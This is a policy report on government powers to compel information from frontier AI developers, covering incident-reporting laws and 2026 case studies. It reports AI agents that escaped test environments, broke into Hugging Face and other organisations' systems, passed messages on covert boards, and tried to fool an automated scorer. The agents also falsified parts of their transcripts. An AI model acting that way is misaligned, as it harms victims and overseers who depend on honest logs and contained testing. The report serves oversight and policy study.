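# Emergency powers to obtain information from AI developers and examine their systems

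## What are emergency information powers, and what would an authority need to know?

Emergency information powers give a government legal authority to compel companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to provide information during a crisis. An official with such a power can order a company to report an event, hand over records, open a system to inspection or answer questions. The powers apply mostly to frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

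Governments want such powers because private companies hold the information. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, concluded that companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez compared AI with older industries. An airline employs engineers who can challenge the aircraft's manufacturer, and it can also rely on an independent investigator. A bank or hospital that uses an AI system cannot inspect the model, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, so users and regulators both rely on the developer's account. European authorities have what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as extensive investigative powers under the EU's AI Act, so Perez overstates the problem in Europe when he finds no mechanism in AI law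 for questioning firms about what they know.

An information power differs from a stop order, which is a legal order to suspend, restrict or shut down an AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress that July, puts the two in separate subsections. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users or shut a system down, and also demand documents and sworn testimony by subpoena, a formal demand that a court can enforce. The Secretary could issue a stop order only after determining that a defined incident had occurred. A subpoena would not require that determination, so the Secretary could use one to find out whether there had been an incident.

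### Why finding out comes before stopping

An official who cannot see what a model did will struggle to judge whether to halt it, how narrow to make the order, and when to lift it. All three problems arose in June 2026, when the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a U.S. official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter. The government has not published the order, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company.

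The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every one of them, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. If that is right, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Officials could have run much the same comparison without compelling anyone, since Fable 5 and several of the other models were publicly available. But they could not check from outside whether anyone had used the technique to do harm. That would have required customer records, which Anthropic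 was keeping for 30 days, partly to study such bypasses.

The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials who understood the company's access controls would at least have known that the order would affect every user. Lifting it took more than two weeks. In that time, the company and the government reviewed the evidence together, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. No statute set out these steps. Perez found no AI instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

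Perez argues that nobody can act to stop conduct that nobody has observed, and that the party best placed to observe a model has a financial interest in keeping it running. The logic seems sound when measured against the June episode, but there is little data on how often ignorance is the real obstacle. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. When a stop was possible but absent, the classification scheme allowed only two causes, a lack of legal authority or a lack of technical means, so it could not identify cases where the regulator simply did not know about the conduct.

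Stopping an AI system can also destroy evidence. Cutting power to a server, for example, may corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct events. Lawmakers can guard against this with a preservation duty, which is an obligation to keep evidence unaltered. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a stop order to preserve the system's weights and telemetry.

### The evidence and who holds it

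Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so developers guard them closely, and handing them to an investigator is itself risky. The developer holds them, often on a cloud provider's machines.

Logs are stored records of what a model was asked, what it produced and which actions it took. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what logs contain for an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. A complete log includes the user's instructions, any web pages or emails the model read, its written reasoning and its final actions. It also covers the scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and runs its tools. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an authority that demanded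 them six weeks after an incident might have found them deleted. Anthropic kept them for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

Telemetry is data that running systems record automatically, such as computing load, network traffic and access records. Developers collect it on their own systems and cloud providers on theirs. It could matter most when a developer has lost track of a model. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it and what legal powers the response would need. In that case, the cloud provider's telemetry might be the earliest evidence of the copying, and an authority with power to obtain information only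 from the developer could not demand it.

Evaluation results are findings from tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The developer has most of them, and outside testers have their own.

Customers and victims hold information that the developer lacks. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has the agent's records, and an individual user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had. Victims have records from their own machines, which may be enough to stop an attack but not to explain it. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from.

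### Five things an authority might demand

| Demand | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | What does the company believe happened, and when? | Is the company's account complete? |
| Existing records | What was the system asked, and what did it do? | What would it do in conditions that have not yet arisen? |
| Evaluation results | Has the model shown a dangerous capability in tests? | What did the tests miss? |
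| Access to the model | Can outsiders reproduce the behaviour? | What did the model do to a particular victim last week? |
| Testimony | What did staff know, and what did they decide? | Why did the model behave as it did, if staff do not know either? |

An incident report is the easiest of these to obtain but provides the least information. Regulators disagree about its purpose. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some want enough detail to work out causes, while others want only to know that something deserves a closer look. The European Commission asks for a likely cause in the initial report and the definitive cause in a final report. Officials may learn very little from early reports based on open-ended questions unless a formal investigation follows. Even then, they may not receive the findings. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to investigate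 an incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds no specific requirement to report the result.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ezell and colleagues use as a case study, shows how public reports can omit records that an investigator needs. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the attack but left out the records needed to explain why the assistant followed the instructions: the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. Without these, outsiders could not judge whether the repair was adequate. Investigators would need to interpret the written reasoning carefully, since it does not always match the process that produced a model's answer.

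Evaluation results are the only item on the list that can warn of harm before it happens, but the developer usually designs the test and interprets the score. Many developers have promised extra precautions once a model passes a set threshold of dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

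An investigator with access to the model itself can repeat an incident, or try a test that the developer did not, by running the same version in the same software environment. This requires technical staff whom many regulators lack. A model's weights also contain no record of past conversations, so access can complement logs but not replace them.

Employees can tell an authority things that nobody wrote down. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company whose own tests suggest that its new system will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with staff, a hotline with trained experts, and auditors who work inside the company. But staff can only report what they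 understand. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

### Three routes and four tests

A government can get information from an AI company in three ways. First, the company may provide it voluntarily, most often to a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute. Most pre-deployment access, which lets an outside body test a model before its public release, has been voluntary. Second, a law may require companies to report routinely, either on a schedule or after a defined event. Third, an authority may compel a particular company to produce particular evidence in a crisis.

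Four tests help in comparing them:

- Speed is the time between an event and the moment when officials have something they can use.
- Depth is how close they get to the raw evidence, as opposed to a company's summary of it.
- Reliability depends on whether anyone outside the company can check the information, and on what happens to a company that withholds or distorts it.
- Cost to the company covers staff time, exposed trade secrets and any added risk that someone steals the weights.

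These conflict with each other. A report due within a day cannot contain a finished analysis of causes. Officials also need resources to process reports, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises weighing the reports' reliability against those resources. Voluntary access can sometimes give the government more information than compulsory reporting. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government testers early access to certain new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside them. This access offers far more than an incident report contains, but it depends on the company's continuing goodwill.

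A real case can fit more than one route. Anthropic's cooperation in June was voluntary in that no subpoena required it. But two of its models were offline until the government was satisfied, so the stop order partly served as an information power.

### What counts as a crisis

There is no agreed legal definition of an AI crisis. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also covers interference with a shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in Congress, uses the term "critical safety incident", which also covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Theft of a model's weights would therefore meet that bill's definition but, on its face, not the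 AI Kill Switch Act's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, includes even an injury to a single person.

If officials are still arguing over whether an event has crossed the line, they may not act at all. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments fix the trigger conditions in advance, subject to democratic accountability. A fixed trigger still leaves a circular problem. For instance, an official would normally need the developer's logs to discover that something had been concealed from a monitoring system. If the law gives officials access to those logs only after someone has established the concealment,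 the power comes too late to be useful.

Here, "AI crisis" means an event involving an AI system that threatens severe harm to many people or to essential services and leaves officials less time to decide than routine reporting would take. Credible evidence that such an event is near also counts, even before any harm is proven.

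## What do AI companies disclose without being compelled?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Each company decided what to publish and when. Their disclosures, and the outside reviews that followed, are good evidence of what a government would learn in a crisis if it relied on companies to volunteer information.

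### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way onto it and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

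| Date | Who learned what | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team learned that an agent was using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff learned that agents in a cybersecurity test were scanning the internal network, and advised that the test need not stop | A monitoring alert |
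| 5 July | OpenAI's responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in on an internal software server | An alert after the server failed |
| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's blog |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff learned of suspicious activity in the company's research systems, but saw no link to Hugging Face | A monitoring alert |
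| 20 July | Both companies learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | They compared evidence |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI's announcement |
| 5 August | The audience at Black Hat, a security conference, learned that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May | A talk by OpenAI staff |
| 26 August | The public learned that OpenAI had missed several warnings | OpenAI's technical report |

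On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any of its data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The connection depended on records from both companies. An official with full power to demand OpenAI's records on 17 July would have had no obvious reason to use it, unless Hugging Face had already recognised the server's name and passed it on.

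OpenAI went public one day after making the connection. Its first post (OpenAI, 2026) described the findings as preliminary and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The post did not mention the warnings from May and June, which became the main news when the technical report came out, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Part of the problem was that the leaders who handled the 5 July break-in did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen it in May, so even a fully candid manager could not have told the government about it.

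The first post was also incomplete, at best, about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An authority would need to know about the falsification because it affects how far investigators can trust the logs and whether the AI Kill Switch Act's provision on concealment would apply.

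On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes the first request as one for the agents' traces, a record of every action they took and every system they touched. OpenAI replied the same day that it was still conducting a thorough review, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had promised to publish a technical report afterwards.

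OpenAI released less in August than Delangue had asked for. The summary that accompanied the report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contained short excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages rather than full traces. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the 37-page report left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. The report also contained no code. Hugging Face had published its own account four weeks earlier, which included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

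### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Starting on 23 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company whose test environments it had been using. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

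Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. In the most serious case, a model had obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, so for about three months the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked for this problem, while both Anthropic and Irregular believed that the test machines had no internet access. A duty to report incidents would have produced nothing in those months, because nobody knew there was anything to report. A duty to review test logs, or an inspector with the right to sample them, might have uncovered the incidents.

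Anthropic did not name the victims. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and held back the others to protect the organisations concerned. It was also discussing an outside review by METR, which would see all the transcripts and be able to query the models involved.

### Outside researchers, on the company's terms

METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack shows in detail what a company will disclose to outsiders after an incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, beginning on 29 July. After the researchers raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, the company invited them back twice and gave them a broader set. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.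 They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

OpenAI limited what the researchers could examine and publish. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, though the researchers' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred.

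Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They acknowledge that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. A government investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

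A separate exercise began on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from each group spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The two had access to internal code and documents, held about a dozen staff interviews, and wrote a 61-page report for the company's internal use. They found several gaps. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the repairs, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

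Companies have also given outsiders this kind of access when nothing had gone wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR spent four weeks assessing the danger from AI agents that work inside the companies.

### Access for governments

Government testers have mostly received narrower access, limited to models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI looks mainly for national security risks in cybersecurity, biology and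 chemical weapons.

In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and Britain's AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings on both with the caution that their time had been limited. AISI has continued to publish some results. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, it cited an AISI evaluation in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack, were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. Voluntary testing had therefore given warning of the ability, though it could not reveal that an attack was under way. Neither institute can force a company to submit its next model, so any company can stop taking part.

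President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second American channel for voluntary disclosure and gave officials from several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to design it. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, their first main task was to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold above which it would count as a "covered frontier model". The second was to write a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether their models crossed that threshold. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The president had withdrawn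 an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI companies less competitive.

The order lets companies refuse. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause saying that the section should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form. That qualification seems fair, because in the same month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the directive that took two of its models offline, and a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

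Outsiders cannot judge the scheme's terms, because the administration kept the framework confidential. In a letter of 9 September, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves, since a published list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well on it. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the rules on how long testers keep a model, who may publish the results, or what happens if a company withdraws partway through.

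On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the commitments. Independent firms are to carry out the audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, describing the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. In December the White House said that all six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

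An auditor could see parts of a company that a government tester never sees, including the kind of monitoring that failed at OpenAI in July. But normally an auditor reports to the client, and the client decides what to publish. Officials would gain much more from the Accord if they received the full audit reports. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could withdraw without breaking the law.

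In May 2026, the European Commission had an offer of access from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. It could only negotiate, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August. It made formal requests to the companies after that date. The two companies had comparable models, and the Commission could not tell from their different responses whose models carried more risk.

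The July attack also exposed a gap in agreements to test models before release. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so on its face, a promise of access before release would not have covered it. Governments could close this gap without new legislation if companies agreed, since METR had already assessed internal models at four of them earlier in the year.

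### How far can a government rely on goodwill?

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is its speed. OpenAI told the public about its role within a day of discovering it, and had outside researchers in its offices nine days after the discovery. Anthropic contacted the victims within three days of identifying the incidents and told the public within six. A company resisting a subpoena could spend longer than that arguing about its scope. But these times are counted from when each company noticed the problem. Anthropic disclosed its earliest incidents three months or more after they happened, and OpenAI gave its full account more than six weeks after the attack.

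AI companies have been more candid than a sceptic might expect. Anthropic's disclosure is the stronger evidence, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet for some time. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had the name of an OpenAI server in its files. Even so, OpenAI eventually published embarrassing details that outsiders were unlikely to find, such as the advice in June to let the test continue.

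A government cannot learn from two disclosures how many other companies have found something similar and said nothing, or have never looked. Anthropic encouraged other developers to review their own tests, but its appeal did not oblige them to report the results. A government that sees only the incidents companies choose to reveal may conclude that the most open companies are the most dangerous. It might then direct its questions at those companies, giving the others a reason to stay silent.

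Cooperation also makes evidence easier to use. OpenAI's test had launched tens of thousands of agents, and each transcript the researchers received was extremely long. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled the data. Even then, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. A hostile company could hand over every transcript officials demanded without helping to interpret them, and few regulators could make sense of them quickly on their own. This help seems to me the most underrated advantage of voluntary cooperation, and a legal power would not replace it.

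Voluntary disclosure is less reliable when an investigator wants something that the company would rather keep. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, but its chief executive still had to ask publicly for the traces. METR and Redwood could not look into the events of May. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working partly for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can allow a company to claim legal privilege over the results.

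OpenAI also decided for itself what evidence to keep. When it rebuilt the damaged server in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board. It had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may well survive, but a less careful company could have lost them.

A safety institute could try to fix some of this by asking developers to promise in advance that they will preserve logs after an incident and admit government investigators within a set number of days. Companies might accept, particularly if the alternative were legislation. But the promise would matter most when keeping it would hurt the company, and if it were not legally binding, the institute could do little about a refusal except publicise it.

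Some American officials acted before OpenAI had finished its account of the attack. In August, a coalition of states that included Alabama wrote to the company to demand transparency, The Jerusalem Post reported, and an investigation involving Alabama's attorney general followed.

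## What must companies report routinely, and how quickly?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents to an authority. But the American laws define these incidents narrowly and may not cover break-ins like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration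 Portal*, 2026).

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be penalized for failing to do so. A start-up with enough funding to train such a model but few customers could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under these laws.

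The three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
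- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first three require harm to have already happened. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states unless it led to someone's death or injury. The FRONTIER Act bill would count the theft as an incident even without such harm.

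California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour duty applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so before any harm has occurred, only a case of deception could trigger it.

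The reports can be very short. The states' reporting forms call for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The laws don't require the company to name the victim, explain the cause or attach a log.

In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The limit in New York and Illinois is also $1 million for a first violation, but rises to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer that qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

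Large developers must also send each state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that a company never plans to release. The company carries out the assessment and writes the summary.

### Europe's wider definition

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Models with systemic risk have capabilities at or near the frontier, and their effects could spread widely across the EU.

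The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's ordinary answers contributed to one user's death, the provider might have to report it in Europe. The state laws would probably not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model and nobody had tampered with its weights.

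The AI Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports. The specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of detailed commitments that providers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. For companies that have not signed, the only deadline is the phrase "without undue delay".

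Companies must report much more under the Code than under the states' rules. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. It must also describe the available material on the model's role in the incident. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a standard form in November 2025.

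The penalties are also heavier. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The deadlines

| Law | Event | When the clock starts | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
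| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
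| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider learns that its model was involved | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days | Same |

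### An example: an agent enters another company's servers

Suppose a developer finds on day 0 that one of its agents left a test environment and entered another company's servers. Nobody was hurt, and the damage seems small.

The three states would probably not require a report. Nobody has tampered with the model's weights, the loss of control has injured no one, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for a report is deception, and an agent that found an unguarded route to the internet has not deceived anyone. If it hid its route from the company's monitoring, the developer would still have to decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable lawyers could disagree. The same question applies to the transcripts that OpenAI's agents partly falsified during the Hugging Face attack.

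The deadlines could also shift. Suppose staff read the agent's transcripts on day 10, find that it altered a monitoring log, and accept that this meets the definition. The company would have until day 13 to tell New York and Illinois. California's deadline would be day 25, if "discovering" an incident means recognising that the event qualifies as an incident.

In Europe, a company that has signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI* should report by day 5, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If it files that day, the first update is due by day 33. If it resolves the incident on day 40, the final report is due by day 100.

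Even in this case, the company could argue that it need not report the event. The Code's glossary does not define a serious cybersecurity breach, and the outcomes that Latham & Watkins list do not include one. The company might therefore call the event a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The Code requires companies to report near misses only when they seem connected to an actual serious incident. It is also less clear that the AI Act applies if the agent ran on a prototype the company never intends to release.

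If the company reports on day 5, the AI Office will know whose servers the agent entered and what the company thinks happened. It will probably know that transcripts exist, because the company must describe the available material, but it will not have them. So it cannot check the chain of events, and it may not know whether other agents did the same thing in earlier tests. The report need not include the victim's records either, though they might contradict the company's account. A full analysis of the cause may be months away.

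Outsiders know even less about how well these duties work in practice. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

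### Can the authority demand more?

SB 53 does not authorize California's Office of Emergency Services to ask follow-up questions, demand logs or send inspectors. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but does not have to.

New York goes slightly further. Large developers must register with the state and name three contacts, one of whom receives inquiries from officials, although the law does not expressly require anyone to answer them. More importantly, the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI oversight office add reporting requirements by rule, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could require a second, fuller report, perhaps with logs attached. But it would have to write the rule before the crisis, and it is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*,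 reported on its first full-time employee in September. In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. State officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the company may first redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The audit covers whether the company follows its own safety framework and publishes what it should, so the report may contain little about a particular incident.

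Of the four authorities, only the European Commission has a direct power to ask for more information, including access to models, under the same law that requires the reports. The state laws leave powers under other laws intact, so an attorney general who receives a report, as in Illinois, may be able to investigate under those laws.

### The case for reporting duties

A company can write a four-item report in an afternoon, and it does not have to hand over its weights or source code. The states also exempt these reports from their public-records laws. In Europe, the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

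Even a short report can show an authority where and when to look. If a company keeps logs for only 30 days and discovers an incident on the day it happens, a report within 72 hours leaves officials 27 days to ask for the logs, while a report on the last day California permits leaves them 15. All three states can pass reports to other government bodies, so New York could alert California well before California's deadline. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

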